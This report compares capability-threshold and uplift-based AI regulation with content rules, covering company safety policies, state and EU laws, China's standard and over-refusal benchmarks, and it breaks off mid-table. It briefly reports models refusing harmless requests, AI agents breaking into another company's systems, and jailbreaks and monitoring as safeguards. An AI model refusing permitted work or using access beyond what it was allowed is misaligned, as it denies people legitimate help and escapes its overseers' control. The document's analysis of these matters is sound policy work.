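# Capability Thresholds and Uplift as a Basis for AI Regulation

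## What capability thresholds and content rules are

Governments and AI companies can use content rules or capability thresholds to restrict what AI models may do in sensitive fields such as biology, chemistry and computer security. A content rule forbids or restricts outputs by topic or type, whatever the model's ability. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a model becomes subject to extra duties or safeguards. The current debate over which of them AI regulation should be based on began around 2023 and has since moved from research papers into company policy and state law.

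*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, describes two models with different abilities in biology. One is a chatbot that can answer primary-school questions and some secondary-school ones. The other is a general-purpose assistant that can design a new pathogen and order its manufacture by itself. If a user asks both models the same question about dangerous viruses, a content rule on that topic covers both answers or neither. A capability threshold exempts the chatbot and places heavy duties on the assistant's developer, even if nobody has yet asked the assistant about viruses.

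The threshold is meant to reflect uplift, the increase in a person's ability to complete a task when using a model, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is what the person could use without the model, such as search engines, textbooks or older models. In an invented example, 10 of 100 novices (people without specialist training in the field) complete a difficult laboratory task with a search engine alone, and 25 complete it when they also have a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 2.5. If only 10 complete it with a weaker model, that model provides no uplift, even if it discusses the subject freely. "Meaningful" uplift is uplift large enough to matter for regulation, and many documents call it "material" or "significant" instead.

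Anderljung and colleagues argued that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to it significantly raises the risk of harm over what was attainable without it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis to which more than 100 experts contributed, define an uplift study by the same comparison and give plain internet access as an example of a baseline. They use "marginal risk" for the risk that a model adds beyond existing models and other technologies. The choice of baseline matters because a new model may give a great deal of uplift over a search engine and hardly any over last year's model. The term "uplift" is also used more loosely. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, defines capability uplift as the ability of AI systems to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human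 expertise, which makes it a property of the system and mentions no baseline.

Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a capability, such as refusals, filters, vetted access and monitoring. Many work by topic. A classifier, for example, is a separate model that checks requests or outputs and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as dangerous. A company that uses capability thresholds may therefore run a filter that looks very much like a content rule, and a user whose request is refused cannot tell which kind of policy caused the refusal. Under a threshold, however, the developer adds the filter when tests point to a dangerous level of ability, and a model that falls well short doesn't need it. The threshold refers to ability before any safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, defines capability thresholds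 by what a model could do "absent mitigation measures", so a model that refuses every dangerous request may still have crossed one.

### Knowing a fact and completing a task

Much of the information that worries regulators is already public, and a person who has it may still be far from able to act on it. For example, a written protocol for growing cells in a dish gives the temperature and timings, but if the culture dies, a beginner can't tell whether the cause was contamination, stale medium or rough handling.

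Researchers call the missing part tacit knowledge, practical expertise that people usually gain only through hands-on work. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, the distinction between access to information and operational skill has framed this literature since it began, and lack of skill remains a significant barrier for non-experts. The review adds that people with some university biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, since they can ask more precise questions and check the answers.

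A model does differ from a textbook in that the user can ask it for help when something goes wrong. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that a website offers no real-time help to someone stuck in a complex and unfamiliar process, while a sufficiently advanced model might. There is evidence that models can help with troubleshooting. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the leading model scored 43.8 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised questions about laboratory problems, while virologists answering within their own areas scored 22.1 per cent. Bengio and colleagues cite a similar finding for OpenAI's o3 model, which did better than 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Because these tests only scored answers to questions, they show that the advice is good but not whether a novice could carry it out.

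Researchers disagree about how far good advice can take a novice. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses on the way to building an explosive. The case shows that a determined individual can succeed, but it is little evidence of how many others tried and failed, and it concerns chemistry, not living organisms. Revill and Jefferson (2023), writing on bioterrorism, call tacit knowledge a "somewhat slippery" concept and argue that information technology has already helped erode parts of it. Part of the disagreement may be about what the term means. A chatbot can supply a good deal of tacit knowledge if the term means whatever textbooks leave out and an experienced colleague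 could explain, but much less if it means physical and perceptual skill gained through practice.

The same help can also serve good or harmful ends, depending on who receives it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that uplift is a route to harm but could equally support discovery, by passing on the tacit knowledge that biology experiments depend on. A large uplift figure is therefore not evidence of danger on its own, because the danger depends on which task was measured.

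### The order of steps in a threshold regime

A threshold regime begins with a threat model, which is a description of how harm could come about. It specifies an actor, an aim and the stages in between. For instance, a small group with undergraduate science training might set out to produce a known biological agent. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the most common threat models as assistance with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

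Policy writers use the threat model to work out which ability would matter. They look for the stages at which the actor would fail without help, and for what a model would have to do to change that. Google DeepMind, whose framework METR quotes, defines its levels as the minimal set of capabilities that a model must possess to cause severe harm along a given path. Much discussion of sensitive topics therefore falls outside the threshold. An account of past attacks may be unpleasant to read, but the group in the example is not held back by a lack of history.

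Developers then test for the ability, usually before release and often during training and after release too. Testing requires elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. Without it, a strong model can appear weak. Anderljung and colleagues want outside experts to run tests as well, with enough time, money and access to the model, because a shallow audit gives false assurance.

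The result decides what happens to the model, and Anderljung and colleagues sketch four outcomes:

- If severe risk is very unlikely even after later improvements to the model, no extra restriction follows. The school-biology chatbot is their example.
- If testers find no severe risk but remain unsure, the developer watches closely for a period, perhaps 12 months, and keeps the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it up) away from high-risk parties. Their example is an assistant that reads and synthesises scientific literature as well as a person does but produces no new insights.
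- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer may release the model behind safeguards, such as identity checks on customers or a ban on certain applications. An assistant that helps to create vaccines, and could also help to predict pathogens that evade them, belongs here.
- If no safeguard brings a severe risk down with enough confidence, the developer does not release the model, protects it from theft and considers deleting it.

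Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they had no definitive evidence of such a capability. The burden of proof can therefore fall on showing that a model is below a threshold, with the developer treating the model as having crossed it until then.

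Some risk remains after safeguards are in place, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. The most direct way to decide would be to set a risk threshold, a limit on the probability and severity of harm that is tolerated. Aviation regulators set such limits, for example on the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum considers reliable risk estimates very hard to produce for AI at present. It regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise because they are more closely related to actual harm than the amount of computation used in training, and testers can measure capabilities more easily than risk. However, a threshold based on capability alone may miss how people use the model. Assessments also become outdated as users discover new techniques and developers attach new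 tools. Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a lighter version of the assessment at regular intervals, such as every three months.

### From a white paper to state law

When Anderljung and colleagues published their proposals in 2023, many existing and planned AI rules dealt with particular settings, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. They argued that such rules would leave some severe risks uncovered because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model can fail, and models spread quickly through open release, imitation or theft. They proposed safety standards, reports to regulators, and enforcement that might extend to licences. They defined "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They acknowledged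 that this definition was awkward, because a regulator would have to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules applied to it. Some of them preferred a definition based on whether a developer was pushing the limits of what AI can do. In general use, "frontier model" now means one of the most capable general-purpose models.

Company policies developed at about the same time. METR introduced the idea of a corporate frontier safety policy in 2023, and a first company piloted one that September. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, contains eight undertakings. The companies promised to set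 thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to explain how they had chosen them, to continue only where the residual risk would stay below them, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments were voluntary, and each company could define its thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the context of use. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

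By December 2025 METR counted 12 companies with published policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds, and lawmakers had begun to make the practice mandatory. California enacted its frontier AI law in September 2025, New York followed in December, and Illinois passed one in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. All three laws define a frontier model by a compute threshold of 10^26 operations used in training. California requires its larger developers to publish a framework that includes the capability thresholds they use. Developers there must therefore have capability thresholds if their training runs and companies are large enough, but they write the thresholds themselves. Further rules may follow, since Governor Gavin Newsom of California proposed baseline safety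 standards and mandatory third-party oversight on 18 November 2026, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*.

### Four positions

People in the debate disagree about what a regulator should examine. Supporters of uplift-based regulation would examine whether a model materially reduces the expertise or effort needed for a complex harmful task, and would place obligations on the pathogen-designing assistant but not the school chatbot. Supporters of content rules would examine the output and forbid certain kinds from any model. Others would regulate what people do with models and strengthen defences outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Supporters of compute and company-size triggers would examine the computing power used in training and the developer's revenue, which a regulator can establish without testing for dangerous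 abilities. These approaches can be combined, and the state laws already combine two of them.

Their disagreements are largely about questions that the definitions leave open. One is how much uplift is meaningful, for which users and against which baseline. Another is whether anyone can measure uplift when law and ethics rule out the most realistic experiments. Most of the thresholds described so far also assume that a person does the work with a model's advice. It is unclear how they apply to autonomous execution, in which the model uses tools and carries out many of the steps itself with little human direction. A final question is how a statute can attach duties and penalties to test results if the tests remain uncertain.

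## The case for regulating by uplift

The argument for regulating by uplift starts from what stops people causing complex harm and ends with a claim about who should carry legal duties. It has four steps:

1. Expertise and effort are the main limits on complex harms, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network.
2. A model that removes those limits enlarges the group of people able to cause the harm.
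3. The topic of a conversation is a poor guide to whether a model does this, because most talk of pathogens or software flaws is harmless.
4. Duties should therefore depend on a model's ability.

### Expertise and the other barriers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, describes scarce human expertise as "currently the primary barrier" to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief based on discussions among its member companies and biosafety experts, is more cautious. It says that information alone may not be enough for someone who has no laboratory and cannot obtain dangerous materials.

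Suppose that an attack has three stages, all of which must succeed, and that a novice has a 10 per cent chance of obtaining materials, a 5 per cent chance of completing the laboratory work and a 50 per cent chance of completing the final stage. If the stages are independent, the overall chance of success is 0.25 per cent. A model that raises the laboratory figure to 20 per cent raises the overall chance to 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but quadrupling the laboratory figure would quadruple the overall chance whatever the other two figures were, unless one of them was zero. If controls on materials stopped every novice, for example, the overall chance would stay at zero however good the model's advice was.

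The argument therefore needs only a weaker premise than the usual one that expertise is the main barrier. Expertise has to be a real barrier, and no other barrier can be enough to stop every attack. This premise is probably safest in computer security, where an attacker needs no controlled materials and can often reach the target from anywhere. In biology it depends on how well the other barriers hold, and the Forum notes that many of those are unrelated to AI.

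### How many more people could do it

One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns novel weapons, which a team would normally need one of a small number of world-leading specialists to develop (the policy's example is "hundreds"). A lower threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, and there are many millions of them. If one person in a million were willing to attempt mass murder, there would probably be none among the specialists and ten among 10 million graduates.

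That comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, because it treats attackers as a random sample of graduates. An attacker also needs money, patience and somewhere to work unnoticed, and a model provides none of these. People who would do harm if it were easy may still give up if it is only easier than before. The increase in capable people is therefore an upper limit on the increase in danger. It is still a reason for concern, because even a few more attackers could do enormous damage.

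The expectation that danger comes from large numbers of users has affected which safeguards companies choose. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. The weapons threat it had in mind involved many users with access to an unguarded model. It reasoned that a universal jailbreak, one technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests, was more likely to give them that access than a theft by one of the few employees able to steal the weights.

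OpenAI distinguishes a High level of capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from a Critical level, which could open unprecedented ones. At the Critical level, the user may already be an expert, and the concern is that the model could help them build a worse weapon. The case for the upper thresholds therefore depends more on how severe the harm would be than on how many people could cause it.

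### Why topic is a poor guide

Microsoft's framework, as METR quotes it, rates a model "low" for weapons risk if it doesn't answer questions about developing weapons, or if it answers with information already public. A model that discusses the subject freely can therefore receive the same rating as one that refuses to discuss it.

A request that seems harmless by topic can also be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum counts acquiring equipment and troubleshooting protocols among the bottlenecks, and a request for help with either may never mention a weapon. A student and an attacker whose cell cultures have died could type the same question. A rule strict enough to catch the attacker would also block people working on treatments and industrial biology, which the Forum lists as benefits of the same models.

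Once a developer knows that a model is dangerous, the topic of a request still helps in deciding whether to block it, because a filter examining a single request has little to go on besides its content. Anthropic's current policy combines classifiers with exemptions for trusted users, so a user's identity can outweigh the topic. The weakness of topic as a guide is a good reason not to use it to decide which models to regulate, but it does much less to settle how a regulated model should respond to an individual question.

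### A precedent in biological research

American policy on dual-use research, meaning research that could help or harm, has moved in a similar direction. Under rules from 2012 and 2014, federal oversight covered only work that involved both one of 15 listed agents and toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment. A laboratory could create something dangerous from an unlisted organism without coming under these rules.

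In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a replacement policy with two categories. The first combined a longer list of agents with nine experimental outcomes. The second had no list and covered any pathogen that researchers could reasonably expect to turn into one with enhanced pandemic potential, so oversight depended on what an experiment might produce.

The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the same office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The deadline passed that September without a replacement. The order still defined the research it covered by its outcomes, listing seven, such as making an agent more transmissible.

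The precedent supports the view that a list of subjects misses some dangerous work, but it doesn't show that lists are useless, since the 2024 policy kept one. Regulating outcomes can also be difficult. Researchers and their institutions had to predict an experiment's result before doing it, much as an AI developer has to predict what users will manage to do with a model. An uplift threshold also applies to what a person can do with a model, which is harder to define than the pathogen properties covered by the research rules.

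### From ability to duties

Basing a developer's duties on its model's abilities is justified only if three further conditions hold. Someone must be able to measure those abilities well enough to act on the results, the required safeguards must reduce the danger, and the developer must be well placed to apply them. The last condition is plausible while the model runs on the developer's own computers, but much less so once anyone can download it.

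If those conditions hold, the main advantage of regulating by uplift is that it is proportionate. The burdens fall on a few strong models and can increase with their abilities, while users of weaker models can ask what they like. Because of its doubts about materials and laboratories, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies use the biosafety threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards. An uncertain measurement may be good enough for that purpose even though it would be a weak basis for a ban.

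### How companies word their thresholds

The Forum found that its members' biosafety thresholds were slight variations on one idea. Each depended on whether a model could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The comparison covered Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and was accurate as of May 2025. Some companies added a test of practical success. Amazon's threshold required that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, and one of Meta's required that small groups could "consistently" carry out complex laboratory protocols. Several companies, but not all, also had thresholds for help to experts.

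METR's wider comparison of 12 companies shows less agreement about what should happen next. All 12 policies include measures to limit misuse of a released model, and 11 include measures against theft of the weights. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA promise safeguards but have no capability thresholds by METR's count, so a company can adopt precautions without saying what level of ability would call for them.

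The table gives the biological and chemical thresholds of three companies. Anthropic calls its two levels "non-novel" and "novel" weapons production in its policy, and CB-1 and CB-2 in the reports that accompany its models. OpenAI's thresholds come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. Google DeepMind's threshold comes from version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the version that METR compared in December 2025. Google DeepMind calls a threshold a "critical capability level".

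| Threshold | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Classifiers, access controls for trusted users, continuing tests for jailbreaks, and security controls |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that limits novel weapons, so that a well-resourced team could do without a world-leading specialist from design to deployment | Protections at least as strong as for CB-1, applied to more uses; advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to the most concerning threats |
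| OpenAI, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known threats | No release until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk; security controls during development |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the full production cycle of a threat without human intervention when connected to equipment | Safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
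| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1, in METR | Give actors with low to medium resources uplift that adds to expected harm at severe scale, compared with a baseline without generative AI | Security for the weights, limits on misuse, and conditions for halting release or development |

Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High thresholds are similar in substance. Both concern people with basic training and known types of weapon, although OpenAI's threshold specifies a baseline and Anthropic's current text does not. Google DeepMind's wording goes further by referring to expected harm. A tester who applied it literally would have to estimate how often people would attempt an attack and how bad the results would be, so it is close to a risk threshold.

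CB-1 already affects products that the public uses. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections. The safeguards Anthropic planned in 2024 for this level show roughly what crossing a threshold involves. The plan had four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring to detect misuse afterwards, and a procedure for repairing the defences when somebody finds a jailbreak (Anthropic, 2026).

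OpenAI's levels also apply to computer security. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at the Critical level with suitable tools and access can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without a human directing each stage. The company first placed a model at that level on 1 September 2026. These levels are independent of the compute thresholds in state and European law, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the Preparedness Framework and needed an approach that went beyond it.

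### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, the most demanding consequence in any of these policies was Anthropic's. The company described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund interpret this as a promise to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. The promise was always conditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors were passing the same threshold without equivalent ones.

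Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. The existing protections for CB-1 are still commitments, but stronger requirements are now industry recommendations. For example, Anthropic recommends that developers whose models reach CB-2 have security good enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing weights. Its own plan for CB-2, shown in the table, is more modest.

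Some commitments to delay remain, but they are narrow. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all of its leading competitors can show that they have catastrophic risk under control and Anthropic has not yet done the same. Both promises apply only to a "highly capable" model, defined in the policy as one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, so neither CB-1 nor CB-2 triggers a promised delay. A later revision makes clear that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit.

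In the policy itself, Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a company that stopped alone would let less careful developers set the pace. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post published with the new version. Governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and a single company might be unable to meet some of the strictest requirements. The thresholds had also proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. In biology, the company's models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high, and stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies ended.

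Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy also gave it a reason not to recognise that a model had crossed a threshold, because declaring a higher level would have obliged it to adopt very costly safeguards or stop. The change of policy mostly worried them at first, and they still think it makes the release of a model with unacceptable risks more likely. On closer study they came to see the change more favourably, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and partly because it must now publish a risk report every three to six months. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep.

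This episode is a stronger argument against voluntary thresholds than against regulating by uplift. If a threshold burdens only the company that admits to reaching it, a competitor gains by testing less carefully or by keeping quiet. A law that applied to every frontier developer would reduce that advantage. Anthropic acknowledges this in its policy, which recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether the case is good enough. But a law alone would not resolve the ambiguity in the test results, which would leave a regulator as unsure as the company was.

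### Whether developers chose thresholds that suit them

The companies that wrote these thresholds profit from releasing models, and there is some evidence that they have adjusted the thresholds to suit their plans. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. According to Williams and Freund, the change also removed a commitment to write a detailed safety case at the lower level. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had not ignored the problem.

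CB-2 changed as well. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks company terms, records that the earlier wording was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert support. Since 26 May 2026, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new test looks harder to meet, because a model could speed up an expert team considerably without being able to replace a specialist the team lacks. The company published its report on Claude Opus 4.8 two days after the change. It later found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence, notes that this finding depends mostly on the model's failures in exercises with human testers.

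OpenAI has also changed its thresholds. Before April 2025, the company said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the revised framework allowed the release of high-risk models with appropriate safeguards, and that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published online, criticizes the document for leaving largely unsettled how much assurance safeguards must provide, and questions whether it is much of a commitment.

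The agreement that the Frontier Model Forum found is weaker support for these thresholds than it may seem. The Forum's members are the companies concerned, although academics and government officials took part in its discussions. The companies' policies are also not independent of each other. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled theirs on it. The six companies may therefore use similar wording because five of them borrowed from the first, and not because each reached the same conclusion separately.

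However, thresholds have placed some burdens on these companies. Anthropic adopted its CB-1 protections in May 2025 without proof that the model needed them. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model was at the Critical level, so it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. It estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, reports that the company has held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's precautions are hard to attribute to thresholds alone, because they were also a response to an incident in July, when its own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

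Most of this evidence concerns who writes the threshold and who judges the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another officer normally make the final decision, and outside review of a risk report is required only in narrow cases. Williams and Freund compare this arrangement to grading one's own homework. Content rules that developers wrote and enforced for themselves would have the same problem. If a public body wrote the thresholds and independent testers applied them, a company could no longer change a threshold when its model came close to it.

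Having outsiders write the thresholds would not answer the objection that the thresholds leave out some harms. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework covers only threats that are plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and whose damage is immediate or cannot be remedied. Slow or diffuse harms don't qualify, and OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework in the same revision. A government could add such harms to its own list, but uplift is a poor measure of some of them. For example, writing a misleading political message doesn't require rare expertise, and the worry is how many a model can produce.

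OpenAI's latest proposal has a related weakness. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, describes a plan by the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman for common standards under which developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass a set limit. The plan would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. Perplexity reflects general ability and does not directly measure whether a novice could complete a harmful task. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

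## The case for rules about content

Uplift is irrelevant for some outputs because the output is itself the harm. A sexual image of a child, or a realistic nude image of a woman made without her consent, injures someone even if nobody uses it as instructions. The injury is the same whether or not the person who made the image could have done so with older software. A regulator who counted only uplift over existing tools might have to conclude that a new image generator did no harm, since other tools could already produce the same images.

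Content rules also have practical advantages. An outsider can check whether a model's output breaks them without access to the developer's tests or internal code. The rules apply to weak models as well as strong ones, which matters because a small, cheap model can make a convincing fake nude. A developer can also find out what is forbidden before building a model, whereas it may discover only after training that the model exceeds a capability threshold.

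The European Union, the United States and China all have rules of this kind. The European ban applies to those who supply or use AI systems, the American law to those who publish images and to the platforms that host them, and the Chinese rules to companies that offer generative AI to the public.

### The European ban on systems

On 2 December 2026, a new prohibition in the EU's AI Act took effect. The text, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), forbids anyone to market, put into service or use AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. Neither clause, as quoted, depends on how capable the system is. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according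 to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court.

The ban applies to providers only if making such material is their system's intended purpose or a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Providers also need adequate technical safeguards, and Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. A provider therefore has to find out what users can readily get its system to produce. This content rule thus includes a modest test of ability, although the test doesn't compare the system with other tools.

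The details also weaken the claim that anyone can check an output by looking at it. Two identical pictures can differ in legality because only one subject consented. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by another law firm, altering an existing picture doesn't count as manipulation if the change exposes no more of the intimate parts and leaves the nature of any sexual activity the same. An inspector might need to see the original picture to apply that test.

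The Council, which represents member governments, added the ban in March 2026, although the European Commission had not proposed it. The European Parliament put forward an equivalent at the same time. The digital rights network EDRi, in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), complains that lawmakers rushed the ban through the wrong procedure when the AI Act already had a proper one, and that companies can still export systems that are illegal inside the EU. The Commission's guidelines on applying the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, so developers had to comply before the guidelines were final. Even so, lawmakers went from a first draft to a binding rule in nine months, which they could hardly have done if they had first needed to agree on how to measure a model.

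### The American law on publication

The Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers both authentic and synthetic images and took effect immediately, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images, and any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request (Federal Trade Commission, 2026). A platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, the law firm Orrick reports in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

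These duties fall on publishers and platforms. The company that built the image generator has none unless it also acts as a publisher or platform. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that removing content after the harm is done is not enough and that the AI Act therefore bans the tools, according to the Romanian agency Mediafax (*UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială*, 2026).

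The American approach has some merit, however. Developments Today's *A federal anti-deepfake regime is moving from statute to platform enforcement* reports that the first person convicted under the Act had used more than 120 AI platforms and models. If that secondhand report is right, any one developer's refusal would hardly have slowed him, whereas a law against publication applied whichever tool he used.

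### The Chinese list of risks

China regulates generative AI services through its 2023 Interim Measures, and supporting documents turn those measures into practical requirements. The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 types of risk in five groups, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

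| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "socialist core values" | 8 | Incitement to subvert state power, separatism, promotion of terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | Discrimination by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Unauthorised use of a person's likeness, defamation, breach of privacy |
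| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine and finance |

The standard's reference methods call for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must contain none of the 31 listed risks. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. The standard also directly limits over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests. A model must refuse no more than 5 per cent of a second set of questions that it ought to answer, including questions about China's political system, history and customs.

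These are the kind of clear, checkable requirements that supporters of content rules want. But a pass mark of 90 per cent allows one in ten sampled answers to contain a listed risk. That may be tolerable for inaccurate or insulting answers but would be reckless for help with a weapon. The list doesn't name help with weapons, although its entries on national security or other illegal content might cover it. A model that could design a pathogen might therefore pass as easily as one that could not.

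The list's contents also depend on who writes it. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* concludes that China's standards reflect its leaders' concern about outputs that the Communist Party finds objectionable. A keyword library that blocks obscenity can block political dissent equally well. An uplift threshold gives a government less room to censor dissent, because officials would have to point to a harmful task that the model makes easier. CSET also questions how far Chinese companies will follow the standards as they rush to release new models. The catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* classes the standard as recommended, but the standard's stated purposes include supporting official filing and registration of AI services, so companies have some reason to meet it.

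### The cost in legitimate requests

Filters and refusals triggered by a topic also block people with good reasons to ask about it. Benchmarks measure how often this happens. An early one, XSTest, used 250 safe prompts worded like unsafe ones and found that models refused some of them because of the wording. OR-Bench extended the method to 80,000 prompts and found that, across 32 models, those better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

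Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tested 19 models on biology in May 2026. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The prompts in each set described the same task but named different targets: an ordinary human protein (benign), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), or one from an organism or toxin under the strictest controls (dual-use). They ran each prompt five times and had three other models classify the answers. A separate set of 15 prompts contained openly harmful requests that any well-designed model should refuse.

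| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Openly harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
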